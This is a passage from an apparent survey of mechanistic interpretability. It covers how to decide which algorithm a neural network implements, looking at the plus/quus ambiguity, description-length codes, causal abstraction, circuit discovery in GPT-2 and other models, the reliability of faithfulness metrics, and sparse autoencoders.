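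Longer reasoning may help too. *DERELAB* (2026) tested a related bias, the tendency to keep a prior belief when new evidence contradicts it. The bias was significant in 17 of 19 combinations of model and type of reasoning, but letting Qwen3-32B reason at length before answering suppressed it. The 2026 models named here are small or medium-sized, so the results may not hold for the largest current ones.

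### Which kinds of entanglement this rules out

This evidence bears most directly on one of the four claims that "entangled" can express, namely that an operation works only for some content. That claim is false for induction heads, which copy random tokens. It is also largely false for binding in LLaMA-30B and for completing ABA and ABB patterns in Llama3-70B, at least across the content tested. Wu and colleagues' network can follow variables in new programs, but they did not test it on new symbols. The claim is partly true for judging arguments, because a model can judge arguments of the same form differently depending on their content.

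The experiments are also evidence against the claim that there is no fact about where an operation ends and its content begins. Exchanging the tags for Alice and Bob changed which country was paired with which person without changing the countries, and replacing one variable's value left the rest of the procedure intact. In both cases, the proposed boundary held when tested. The boundary that Kim and colleagues drew around their circuit failed when the premises were false, although a different one might succeed.

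Nearly all of these experiments changed activations rather than weights, so the claims that operations and content share weights, and that their directions overlap, remain largely untested. Switching off an induction head can show that copying depends on it, but not that its weights store nothing else.

The most successful tests also used items from the prompt, which a network already holds separately from its weights. These tests therefore provide little evidence about operations on facts that the network must recall from its weights.

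## What counts as the same algorithm outside the training distribution

A trained network produces some output for every input it can take, however unfamiliar. When it gives a wrong answer on unfamiliar input, we can say either that it learned the intended algorithm but failed to carry it out, or that it correctly carried out a different algorithm that agrees with the intended one on the training distribution. Anyone extracting the algorithm has to choose between these descriptions, because the extracted program must either reproduce the wrong answers or leave them out.

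### Plus and quus

The philosopher Saul Kripke posed a version of this problem about people in a 1982 book on Ludwig Wittgenstein. Suppose someone has never added a number as large as 57, and now has to work out 68 + 57. The obvious answer is 125. But a skeptic suggests that by "plus" this person has always meant another function, quus:

x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both below 57

x quus y = 5, otherwise

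If the person meant quus, their answer to 68 + 57 should be 5. Every sum they have done fits quus as well as it fits addition, so their past answers cannot show which one they meant. Kripke accepted that 68 plus 57 is 125, but asked what fact about the person makes 125 the right way to continue.

Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*, apply the argument to language models, with the training data in place of the person's past sums. They conclude that no finite test can establish that a model has learned a rule, because testing it on unfamiliar inputs only adds to the list of known answers.

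The same ambiguity could arise for the network that adds modulo 113. If its training set had contained only numbers below 57, no sum would have exceeded 112, so none would have wrapped around. Ordinary addition, addition modulo 113 and quus agree on all 3,249 pairs of these numbers, but for 68 + 57 they give 125, 12 and 5 respectively.

One reply to the skeptic is that a person who means addition is disposed to answer 125 to 68 + 57, whether or not anyone asks. Barman and colleagues object that the same doubt applies to dispositions, because nothing in past use shows that the person has a disposition to add rather than to quadd. The objection has less force for a network, because its weights determine its answer to every input it can take, so a researcher can test it on 68 + 57. But the answer alone does not show which rule the network follows, since a network that answers 5 may be computing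 quus correctly or addition incorrectly.

Kripke's solution was that a community's practice of correcting its members determines which answers are right. By that standard, 5 is an error if the network's users want sums. Barman and colleagues point out that this practice determines the correct answer but doesn't explain what ability produces it. It therefore doesn't help an engineer decide what to extract.

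The weights can help because they show how a network produces the 5. Imagine two networks that both answer 5 to 68 + 57, so testing them on that sum would not distinguish them. In the first, a neuron compares each number with 57 and overrides the sum when either is too large. In the second, the general rule still gives 12 the highest score, but a leftover memorized answer adds an even larger score for 5. The first network's procedure includes the condition in quus, while the second network adds and has a memorized answer that someone might be able to remove.

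The way a network fails also provides some evidence of whether it learned a general rule. Barman and colleagues expect anything that follows a rule to get gradually worse on harder inputs, as memory or precision runs short. Networks trained to add, however, tend to fail suddenly on numbers longer than those in training. This counts against a general rule but isn't decisive, because a network might have a general way to combine digits and still fail because training never adjusted the weights for later positions.

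### A rule plus its exceptions

Information theory offers a way to draw the line without asking what anyone intended. A two-part code describes some data x by first giving a model H and then giving whatever the model leaves open. The best description is the one with the smallest total length:

L(x) = minimum over H of [ L(H) − log₂ P(x | H) ]

Here L(H) is the number of bits needed to write down the model, and P(x | H) is the probability the model assigns to the data. When the model is an exact rule, the second term amounts to a list of exceptions.

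Addition modulo 113 has 12,769 possible questions, and each answer is one of 113 numbers, which takes log₂ 113 ≈ 6.8 bits to record. A full table of a network's answers therefore needs about 87,000 bits. A short program that adds two numbers and takes the remainder might be 300 bits long. If the network gives arbitrary wrong answers to 100 questions, the program also needs a list of exceptions. Each exception needs 13.6 bits to identify the question and 6.8 bits for the answer, so the list adds about 2,000 bits.

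| Description of the network's answers | First part | Second part | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full table | almost nothing | 87,000 bits | 87,000 bits |
| Addition with a list of exceptions | 300 bits | 2,000 bits | 2,300 bits |

The shorter description gives addition as the rule and lists the 100 wrong answers as exceptions. With exceptions listed this way, including the rule would make the description shorter until about 4,200 answers, a third of the table, were wrong.

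If the network computed a version of quus, more than 9,400 of its answers would differ from addition modulo 113. Listing them would take over 190,000 bits, more than the whole table. Adding the condition about 57 to the rule would take only a few dozen bits, so the shortest description would include quus as the network's algorithm. That is the right result for predicting what the network does, because the code separates regular behavior from arbitrary exceptions and includes regular mistakes in the rule.

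The same reasoning supports preferring plus when the only evidence is sums below 57. Neither rule has any exceptions there, and plus is shorter because it lacks the extra condition. However, a rule's length depends on the language used to describe it. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) explains that changing the programming language changes the length of the shortest program by at most a constant, whatever the data. Such a constant hardly matters in a comparison between a rule and a table of 87,000 bits, but it could easily exceed the few dozen bits between plus and quus. In a language with quus built in, quus would have the shorter description.

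A network can also be described either exactly or by a simpler algorithm that is occasionally wrong. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, consider a network that follows a simple algorithm except on one input. They say that, strictly speaking, it implements the version with the exception built in. But the simple version may explain more, especially if the larger system treats the odd output as an error and tends to correct it. Under a description that builds in every exception, no output counts as a mistake, and many philosophers think that a state can represent something only if it can misrepresent it.

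### Structure that a limited observer can find

The shortest description may be impossible to find in practice. A pseudorandom generator is a program that stretches a short seed into a long output that no fast algorithm can distinguish from random numbers. If one had chosen the 100 wrong answers, they would have a compact description, but a researcher without the seed would still have to list them.

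Finzi and colleagues adapt the two-part code to observers with limited computing power. They consider only programs that run within a time limit T, and choose the program P* that minimizes

|P| + E[ log₂ 1/P(X) ]

where |P| is the length of the program in bits and E is the average over possible data X. They call the length of P* the data's epiplexity, short for "epistemic complexity". The second term, computed with P*, is the time-bounded entropy, which measures what remains unpredictable. Pseudorandom data have almost the maximum entropy for such an observer and almost no epiplexity, even though a short program produced them.

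Nobody can search all programs, so the researchers estimate epiplexity by training networks. One method takes the network's loss (its prediction error) on each example when it first sees it, subtracts the finished network's loss on the same example, and adds up the differences. On a graph, this is the area between the falling loss curve and its final level. The area is zero for random data, because the loss never falls, and small for very simple data, because the loss falls at once. Only data with a lot to learn produce a long decline and so a large area. This estimate is rough, and a more rigorous method usually gives values several times smaller, though the two mostly agree on which data contain more structure.

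One test of the idea used cellular automata, rows of cells that switch between 0 and 1. A fixed rule determines each cell's next state from its current state and those of its two neighbors. There are 256 such rules, so each can be specified in 8 bits. The networks were given a row of 64 random cells and had to predict the row after 48 updates. Under rule 15, they quickly learned to predict it perfectly. Under rule 30, they made no progress, so the data had high entropy and no measurable epiplexity. Under rule 54, they kept improving as training continued, which gave a high epiplexity. The three programs that generated the data were equally short, but the amount a limited observer could learn from the data differed greatly.

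The order of the data can also matter. In another experiment, transformers were trained on records of chess games, some with the moves before the final position and others with the final position first. Putting the position first made the records harder to predict, since the network had to work backwards to the moves, but it also raised the estimated epiplexity. A network may therefore learn more about chess from the same games when it can't predict them the easy way.

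The two-part code can separate knowledge from noise, but it does not separate a learned algorithm from facts repeated in its training data. If a training text mentions a thousand times that Warsaw is the capital of Poland, storing the fact once in the model takes fewer bits than encoding it at every mention. The first part of the code then contains both the fact and the operation that retrieves it. Only unrepeated details, such as random passwords, stay in the second part. Finzi and colleagues also caution that epiplexity measures how much structure a network extracts and does not guarantee that the structure will be useful on a particular new task.

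### Comparing the steps inside

A two-part code for a network's answers doesn't capture how the network reaches them. Under causal abstraction, a theory that compares the steps, an algorithm describes a network if changing a variable in the algorithm has the same effect as changing the corresponding part of the network.

Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a task about pairs of symbols. The input is four binary digits, and the question is whether the two pairs are alike, in the sense that both match or both differ. For (1, 0, 0, 0), the answer is no, because the first pair differs and the second matches. A natural algorithm has three steps:

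1. Check whether the first pair matches, and store the result as B₁.
2. Check whether the second pair matches, and store the result as B₂.
3. Answer yes if B₁ and B₂ are the same.

They describe a small network that works this way. Two of its hidden units compute

max(0, x₁ − x₂)  and  max(0, x₂ − x₁)

which are equal, at zero, only when the first pair matches. These units correspond to B₁. To test the correspondence, a researcher copies the two units' activations from a run on (1, 1, 0, 0), where the first pair matches, into a run on (1, 0, 0, 0). The algorithm predicts that the answer will change from no to yes, since B₁ now says "match", and the network's answer does change. This is an interchange intervention. The share of such swaps in which the network's answer agrees with the algorithm's is the interchange intervention accuracy.

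In trained networks, variables rarely correspond to particular neurons. Researchers therefore apply a map to the activations, swap some of the resulting numbers, and reverse the map before letting the network continue. The simplest map is a rotation of the axes. Geiger and others had earlier trained a network on the pairs task and found no groups of neurons that matched the algorithm, but a rotation was enough to reveal B₁ and B₂.

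### When every algorithm fits

Whether an algorithm fits a network depends on which maps researchers allow. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the map only has to be reversible, any algorithm for a task fits any network that solves the task, under fairly mild conditions. The most important condition is that two different inputs never produce the same activations. The activations then identify the input, so the map can handle each input separately, like a lookup table. After a swap, the map can send the result to activations that make the network give the answer the algorithm requires. Suitable activations must also exist in every layer, and the network must have enough parts to match the algorithm's steps.

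They also trained such maps on real networks. The task was to complete sentences in which, for example, Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, so the right continuation is "Juana". The proposed algorithm had one internal variable, recording the order of the names. With a flexible map, the algorithm matched language models of several sizes with 100% accuracy, even when the models had random weights and could not do the task. A model with 410 million weights began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, but a sufficiently complex map gave a nearly perfect match from the start. With linear maps, the match followed the model's performance more closely.

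A perfect match on familiar inputs is therefore weak evidence if the map is powerful enough to perform the computation itself. The learned map failed when Sutter and colleagues tested it on names they had not used to train it. Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem and still consider the unrestricted definition useful as a minimum requirement, but they argue that a good explanation should also predict what happens on new inputs. A child who uses steps 1 to 3 to tell whether two pairs of shapes or faces are alike should also be able to do this with pairs of arrows, provided the arrows enter the same procedure. A map that translates each familiar input separately gives no reason to expect success on new ones.

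This requirement helps with the original question, but it does not make the algorithm unique. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted the explanations of a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each. The network computes XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They found 85 circuits that reproduced the network's behavior perfectly on their own. Each circuit had an average of 536 interpretations of its neurons as logic gates. They also tested two candidate algorithms through interchange interventions and found 159 perfect matches, including some for both algorithms.

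When the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training the network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, up to about four gates, perhaps because each extra task restricts what the neurons can be doing. XOR has only four distinct inputs (apart from added noise), so there are few cases that could rule out an explanation. But Méloux and colleagues found the same problem beyond logic gates, with 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones.

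They leave open whether this matters. Two incompatible explanations may be equally useful if both let people predict and control the network's behavior. For extraction, the difference matters only on inputs where the resulting programs disagree. The programs are most likely to disagree on new inputs, where someone may want to use them.

### Restricting the maps

Allowing only linear maps does not fully solve this problem. A later layer can easily read information that lies along a fixed direction, but *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that linear maps can also find variables that a network does not use.

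Their thought experiment concerns a model that correctly matches verbs to singular and plural subjects. Someone adds a neuron that records whether the subject is male or female, and connects it to nothing. Suppose the activations at this point are two numbers. The first is −3 for "the man" and 3 for "the woman", and no later part reads it. The second is −1 for any singular subject, and later layers choose "are" instead of "is" when it is positive:

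the man: (−3, −1)

the woman: (3, −1)

Now suppose the researcher rotates the axes so that the diagonal direction, which depends on the sum of the two numbers, becomes a single variable. The sum is −4 for the man and 2 for the woman. To swap in the woman's value, the researcher changes the man's sum to 2 and keeps the difference between his two numbers the same, which gives (0, 2). The second number is now positive, so the model writes "are". Gender seems to control the verb only because the swap connected them.

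Such cases also arise in trained models, without an added neuron. Sutter and colleagues examined two-digit addition in Llama 3.1 8B. A plausible algorithm has a variable that records whether to carry a one, so copying "no carry" from 18 + 11 into 27 + 64 should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations had failed to find this variable, but a slightly more flexible linear map found two directions that seemed to contain it. One distinguished sums with a carry from those without, and the other changed the answer. Removing both directions only lowered accuracy from 99.1% to 98.8%, about as much as removing two random directions.

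They also used the same carry information to change answers by amounts other than 10, which has nothing to do with carrying. The small drop in accuracy is strong evidence that the model ignores these directions, but not proof, because models can sometimes compensate for a missing part. The model could also record the carry elsewhere. By contrast, when they tested a genuine feature for singular and plural subjects, the direction that distinguished the subjects largely coincided with the one that changed the verb.

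### Comparing two networks directly

Researchers can also ask whether two networks use the same algorithm without first identifying it. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) alter parts of each network that don't affect its behavior on a task, which produces variants that should use the same algorithm as the original. They then check whether the two networks' activations, after linear transformations, are as similar to each other as each network's activations are to those of its own variants. A score near 1 means that the two networks are indistinguishable by this comparison.

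To calibrate the test, they wrote six procedures for deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sorted the list first, and two looked for duplicates by counting. They then made 100 transformers that implemented each procedure. Pairs of networks with the same procedure scored highly. The average score was 0.43 between different sorting procedures and 0.01 between sorting and counting procedures.

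Judging by the scores, whether a procedure that sorts upwards is the same algorithm as one that sorts downwards seems to be a matter of degree. Sun and Toneva argue that sameness makes sense only relative to a chosen level of detail. Both procedures sort and then check, so they match at a coarse level, but they perform different comparisons, so they differ at a finer level.

The method also works to some extent on language models. Earlier studies found that Pythia and GPT-2 models use different circuits for sentences like the one about Juana and Kristi. In line with this, the average score was 0.13 between the two families, and 0.73 and 0.92 within them. If a large model and a small one share a procedure, studying the small one may be enough, but a high score on familiar sentences does not guarantee that the two will agree on unfamiliar ones.

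### What a network learns easily next

Some algorithms agree on every possible input, so even unlimited testing of answers couldn't distinguish them. To compute 2x + 2, a program can double x and then add 2, or add 1 and then double the result:

2·x + 2  or  2·(x + 1)

In *Using transfer learning to identify a neural system's algorithm*, Morrison, Kriegeskorte and Peters propose to distinguish programs that compute the same function, such as 2x + 2 and 2(x + 1), by what the network learns easily afterwards. Changing the multiplier from 2 to 4 turns the first program into 4x + 2 and the second into 4(x + 1), or 4x + 4. A network that uses the first program should therefore learn 4x + 2 faster than 4x + 4, which would require changing both the multiplier and the added constant.

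They trained 100 small networks on 2x + 2, then continued training copies of each on six pairs of new functions. To count as using either 2·x + 2 or 2·(x + 1), a network had to learn the function predicted for that program faster in at least five of the six pairs. Thirteen networks counted as using 2·x + 2, 54 as using 2·(x + 1), and 33 as using neither. If each comparison had been a coin toss, only about 22 networks would have passed. Two experiments on classifying shapes in pictures also grouped most networks by whether they seemed to detect shapes separately or jointly.

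The transfer test measures which parts of a function can change separately, at least when training makes the change, so it bears directly on entanglement. For example, changing the multiplier in 2·(x + 1) also changes the constant in the result, while in 2·x + 2 the two can change independently.

But it is unclear whether the transfer test identifies steps that the networks actually perform. Morrison and colleagues could not predict the test's groups from the networks' accuracy, even on numbers far outside the training range. Comparing activations did not help either, and comparing weights helped only slightly. They also built a tiny network by hand whose parts clearly double the input and then add 2. With ordinary gradient descent, the test classified it as 2x + 2, as expected. When they changed the training rule to favor weights of similar size, the same network learned 4x + 4 faster, so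 the test classified it as 2·(x + 1).

One response is that the test was wrong about the second case. The other, which Morrison and colleagues take seriously, is that a network's algorithm depends partly on how it learns. The second view would have an odd consequence for extraction, since copying the weights would not copy the algorithm unless the training rule was copied too. But the test may be more useful than a description of the current steps for predicting what happens after further training. The test is also limited because it does not apply to a network that can't learn, and it might take too much training to use on the largest language models.

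### How the data determine the procedure

So far, the question has been how to describe a fixed network. But the training data also influence which procedure the network learns. One example is in-context regression, where a transformer receives several pairs (x, y) in its prompt and has to predict y for a new x. The pairs come from a hidden linear function plus noise. The function changes from prompt to prompt, so the network has to infer it from the examples.

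In *Pretraining Task Diversity and the Emergence of Non-Bayesian In-Context Learning for Regression* (2023), Raventós, Paul and colleagues varied how many different functions the training prompts used. With few functions, the transformer behaved like a method that has a list of the training functions and finds the ones that best fit the examples, and it failed on functions that were not on the list. Above a certain number of functions, it behaved like ridge regression, a standard statistical method that can fit any linear function.

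A case with a single slope shows the difference. Suppose all training functions have a slope of 1 or 4, and the prompt contains the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4). These suggest a slope of 2, which would give 6 for x = 3. With a noise variance of 1, a method limited to the list strongly favors slope 1, the closer of the two, and predicts almost exactly 3. Ridge regression estimates the slope as

w = (sum of x·y) / (sum of x² + λ)

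where λ reflects how noisy the examples are compared with how much slopes vary. With λ = 1, this gives w = 10/6, and the prediction is 5. More examples would bring it closer to 6. On a prompt that really has slope 1, however, the list is an advantage. For the pairs (1, 1) and (2, 2), it leads to a prediction of 3, while ridge regression gives 2.5.

The list-based method therefore does better on familiar functions, but it has to store every function, while ridge regression needs only λ however many functions there are. A two-part code involves the same trade-off between how well a method fits the data and how complex it is. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) uses this trade-off to explain what transformers learn and to predict their outputs throughout training.

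The balance can also shift during training. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025), by Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues, reports that with an intermediate number of functions, transformers first behave like ridge regression and later specialize in the functions in their training set. This is roughly the reverse of grokking. So a network may use a general method partway through training and later abandon it, even though the training distribution has not changed.

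Even above the threshold, it may be an overstatement to call the procedure ridge regression. Barman and colleagues describe experiments in which small transformers trained on linear and polynomial regression tolerated small changes in the distribution but failed sharply after large ones. The formula for ridge regression has no such limit, so a program that contained only the formula would be more general than the network it came from and would not reproduce the network's failures.

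The two methods also differ in how much of the training data they contain. An engineer who extracts the list-based method must also take its list of training functions, because the method gives no answers without it. Ridge regression keeps only a summary of the training distribution, in λ. In both cases, the data influenced which procedure the network learned.

Some researchers have begun to measure how individual parts of a network depend on the data. In *Structural Inference* (2025), Baker, Wang and colleagues asked how a part would respond if the training distribution moved slightly toward, say, computer code or legal text. They mix a small share h of the new data into the original distribution and define the part's susceptibility as

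χ = the rate of change of E[φ] as h increases from zero

where φ is a measurement tied to that part and E is an average over weights close to the trained ones. They can estimate this without retraining the network. In a transformer with about 3 million weights, the pattern of susceptibilities separated induction heads from heads that handle common short sequences.

Parts of a network that respond similarly to changes in the data may belong to the same mechanism, so this method could help researchers find mechanisms they have not thought to look for. Because the method measures responses to very small changes, it may not predict what happens when the data change enough to make the network switch procedures.

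## What circuit discovery and feature finding isolate

Researchers analyze trained networks in two main ways. In circuit discovery, they look for the parts and connections that account for one behavior. In feature finding, they look for directions in activation space that represent recognizable properties of the input. Both methods need example text, and the choice of examples affects the result.

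### A circuit for choosing a name

The best-known circuit comes from GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how this model handles the task from the earlier example of Juana and Kristi. For "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the right answer is "Mary", the indirect object. Wang and colleagues generated sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects, and measured the model's score for the right name minus its score for the other name. The difference averaged 3.56, and the model preferred the right name 99.3% of the time.

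The researchers mainly used a form of activation patching, which copies activations from one run to another, as many of the earlier experiments did. For each sentence, they made a reference version with three different names, such as "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi gave a drink to". Because no name repeats, this version has no single right answer. If replacing one head's output with its output from the reference version reduces the score difference, that head helped to distinguish Mary from John. The researchers also replaced outputs along chosen connections only, to see whether a head affected the answer directly or through another head. They started with the heads that directly affect the output and worked backwards.

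The circuit they found has 26 heads. Its main steps are:

1. At the second "John", some heads find the first "John" and record its position.
2. At the end of the sentence, other heads use this position to steer attention away from "John".
3. The last group of heads, called name movers, attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output.

The third step works for names in general. When the researchers applied a name mover's weights directly to the vector for a name, that name was among the top five predictions more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

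To test the whole circuit, they kept these heads and replaced every other head's output with its average over the reference sentences. The score difference fell by 13%, so the circuit had a faithfulness of 87%.

The circuit could not run alone as a program. Wang and colleagues left the feed-forward layers in place, and the model failed the task when they removed every one except the first. Running the circuit also requires the averages, which remove whatever varies between reference sentences, such as the particular names, but preserve what the sentences share, such as the fact that a name comes next. The researchers computed these averages separately for each template, so the circuit as tested contains some information from its own prompts.

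The circuit also leaves out parts that the model can use. When the researchers switched off all the name movers, the score difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying. Removing a head from a complete circuit should have the same effect as removing it from the full model. But a targeted search found sets of heads whose removal made the circuit and the full model differ by as much as 3.09, or 87% of the original score difference.

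### Where the prompts enter the search

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual procedure in three steps. Researchers first choose a behavior, a set of prompts that produces it and a score. They then decide which units to study, such as attention heads or single neurons. Finally, they patch activations to remove as many connections as possible.

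Their program, ACDC, automates the third step. It starts with the full network G and works from the output back to the input, removing connections to leave a smaller network H. For each connection, it substitutes the activation from a reference prompt and measures how far the predictions of H move from those of G. It removes the connection permanently if

D(G, H without the connection) − D(G, H) < τ

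where D measures the difference between two sets of predictions and τ is a threshold that the researcher chooses. One test used prompts such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 small completes with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 of the model's 32,000 connections, and earlier researchers had already found all 68 by hand.

Testing connections one at a time is slow, so newer methods estimate all their effects together. Attribution patching multiplies the change in each activation by the slope of the score:

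estimated effect = (reference activation − original activation) × slope of the score

A common version, EAP-IG, averages the slope at several points between the two inputs. Researchers then average the estimates over all the prompts and keep the connections with the largest effects.

This average depends on the mixture of prompts. Suppose one connection adds 2 points to the score on a tenth of the prompts and nothing on the rest, while another adds 0.3 points on every prompt. Their average effects are 0.2 and 0.3, so a cutoff of 0.25 keeps only the second. If the set contained only prompts like those in that tenth, the first connection would rank far above the second.

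The reference prompts matter too, because swapping activations between prompts has no effect on anything the prompts share. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) show this in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* with a tiny transformer compiled from a known program. At each position, it outputs the fraction of characters so far that are "x". One connection supplies only the positions of the characters. A search that swaps activations between two inputs leaves this connection out, because the positions are the same in both, while a search that sets activations to zero keeps it, because zeroing destroys the positions. Even when the true program is known, the right circuit depends on whether finding the positions counts as part of the task.

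Results can also change with a different sample of the same kind of prompt. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, computed the exact effects of connections for one input at a time and found that they varied widely between similar inputs. Small changes in the data or settings produced very different circuits. They recommend treating a circuit as a statistical estimate and repeating the search on resampled prompts to see how much the circuit changes.

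### What a faithfulness score measures

The 87% score depends heavily on how researchers run the test, so it does not necessarily mean that 13% of the behavior is missing. Miller and colleagues retested the name circuit with other reasonable choices. When they replaced activations along individual connections instead of whole heads, the median score rose well above 100%, meaning the circuit favored the right name more strongly than the full model did. Scores fell when they used activations from single reference sentences instead of averages, and also when they made replacements at every word position.

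Even the order of averaging and dividing changes the result. Suppose the full model's score differences on two sentences are 4 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's average gives 98%. Dividing for each sentence first gives 75% and 1,000%, which average about 540%. Miller and colleagues found percentages in the tens of thousands on some real sentences.

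They took this variation as a sign that the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual sentences. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) consider the most extreme scores largely harmless. These come mostly from sentences on which the full model gives the two answers nearly equal probability, so the calculation divides by a number close to zero, as in the second sentence of the example.

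Other disagreements are harder to dismiss. *CircuitKIT* (2026) tested circuits in twelve combinations of model and task, and all twelve recovered at least 91% of the model's performance under patching. Setting the parts outside the circuit to zero gave scores ranging from 24% for Gemma 2 2B to 100% for Phi-2, both on the task of choosing a name. One search method also found a circuit that was as faithful as the others but contained none of the heads in the standard circuit for choosing a name.

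Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, compared two search methods on six tasks. They measured overlap as the number of parts two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. Circuits that the two methods found for the same task had an average overlap of only 0.23, while circuits that EAP-IG found for two different tasks averaged 0.56. So the choice of method affected the circuit more than the task did. This fits the earlier finding that several circuits can account for one behavior.

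A high score also doesn't show that a circuit is a single mechanism. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, searched for one circuit on a mixture of two unrelated tasks in Llama 3.1 8B. One was addition, and the other was recalling which object a prompt had placed in which box. Each task's own circuit did badly on the other task:

| Circuit found on | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on boxes |
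|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Equal mixture | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Nearly all the connections in the mixed circuit were also in at least one of the separate circuits. Someone who saw only the mixed circuit's scores could easily mistake two procedures for one.

### Circuits on other prompts

The same problem can arise within a task. Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the wording, the difficulty or the kind of item. They tested whether a circuit from one variant worked on another. In 43 of 136 pairs, each circuit worked on the other's variant. In 86 pairs only one circuit did, and in seven neither did. In Qwen2.5-7B, for example, a circuit for recalling the first object in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on its own prompts and 0.27 on prompts that asked for the eighth object.

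The exception was completing a repeated sequence, where all nine pairs transferred in both directions. Induction heads do this kind of copying, and earlier tests had shown that they work on random tokens. How well a circuit transfers may therefore depend on how general its operation is, as well as on how well the researchers searched for it.

Wu, Tonin and Cevher found that different sentence templates activate different circuits. In GPT-2 small, the templates for matching a verb to its subject fell into two groups, and circuits from different groups barely overlapped. In one test, they patched in a circuit from another sentence to encourage a plural verb, but the model favored a singular one. They argue that no one can list every possible template, so it may be impossible to find a complete circuit for a task. Their new method of estimating effects did find more stable circuits in the simpler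 case where new prompts came from the same templates.

A model can reuse parts of a circuit on different inputs even when the activity of those parts changes. Franco, Rohr and Crovella (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, found that circuits for choosing a name cluster by prompt structure. Across four languages, models reused many of the same parts, but the signals between those parts were often specific to one language. *Discursive Circuits* (2025) examines relations between sentences, such as cause and effect. Its circuits generally worked on other datasets, but reached only 50% faithfulness on the hardest one.

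The name circuit itself passed a harder test of this kind. In effect, it finds the repeated name and chooses the other one, so it should fail if "Mary was happy" comes just before "John gave a drink to", because both names then repeat. In their own version of this test, Wang and colleagues had found that the model's error rate rose from 0.7% to 23%. When they repeated "John" instead, the error rate was only 0.4%, so merely adding a sentence did not cause the errors. This was the weakness the circuit implied, though the researchers noted that someone could have thought of the test without it.

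Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, ran the circuit alone on such sentences. It did better than the full model:

| Sentence | Full model | Circuit | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each sentence names Mary once | 3.48 | 3.12 | 0.90 |
| Mary twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.29 |
| Mary three times | 1.23 | 3.17 | 2.59 |

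This result comes from how the circuit is tested. The original circuit includes a path to the heads that detect repetition from the second "John", but not from "Mary". The test substitutes averages for everything that reaches these heads from the other words, so they respond only to the repeated "John" and the circuit chooses "Mary". The full model receives information about both names, which makes the choice harder.

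When Nainani and colleagues searched for new circuits on these sentences, they found all the original heads again, with 92% and 85% of the connections in common. The heads had a wider use than the original prompts suggested, but describing that use correctly required adding connections to the circuit.

The size of the units also limits what a circuit can separate. Li and Subramani first built circuits from whole attention heads and feed-forward layers. With EAP-IG, the parts common to at least half of a task's examples made up 89% of a typical example's circuit. But removing one task's circuit reduced accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing the circuits of other tasks. When they used single neurons instead, the difference grew to 29.4 points, but the common neurons made up only 4% of a typical example's circuit.

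Deleting an operation's large parts would therefore damage other operations too, and the neurons specific to a task vary too much between examples to describe the operation. Addition was a partial exception. When Li and Subramani removed only the large parts that another task's circuit did not contain, the model lost 95% of its accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks.

### Finding features

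Part of the difficulty with neurons is that many of them are polysemantic, which Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, define as encoding several features in a single neuron. A sparse autoencoder is an extra network that rewrites an activation as a sum of features, only a few of which are active at a time. It takes an activation x from the model and computes a much longer list of numbers f, one for each feature. It then uses this list to produce a copy of x:

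f = max(0, A·x + a)

x̂ = B·f + b

Here A and B are grids of weights, a and b are constants, and x̂ is the copy. Researchers train the autoencoder on the model's activations for a large body of text, without changing the model. The basic training objective is to minimize the average of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

The first term is the error in the copy, and the second is a penalty that keeps most features at zero. The constant λ sets the balance between them. Each column of B is the direction of one feature. Its length is usually fixed at 1, since training could otherwise lower the penalty by making the columns longer and the entries of f smaller. To interpret a feature, researchers look at the text on which it is most active.

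A transcoder has the same design but a different target. It receives the input x of a feed-forward layer and has to predict that layer's output y:

‖y − ŷ‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

where ŷ is the transcoder's prediction. A sparse autoencoder gives a new description of one activation, while a transcoder imitates a step of the computation and can stand in for the original layer.

Both objectives are averages over text, so they depend on which properties occur together. Suppose a model represents French text by the direction (1, 0) and legal text by the direction (0, 1). If the autoencoder's training text contains only French contracts, every activation is (1, 1). Two separate features can reproduce this exactly with a penalty of 2λ, but a single feature in the diagonal direction can do so with a penalty of about 1.41λ, so training favors a single feature for French legal text. That feature can't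 reproduce the activations for French poems or English contracts, so adding enough of them to the autoencoder's training text leads to different features, even though the model has not changed.

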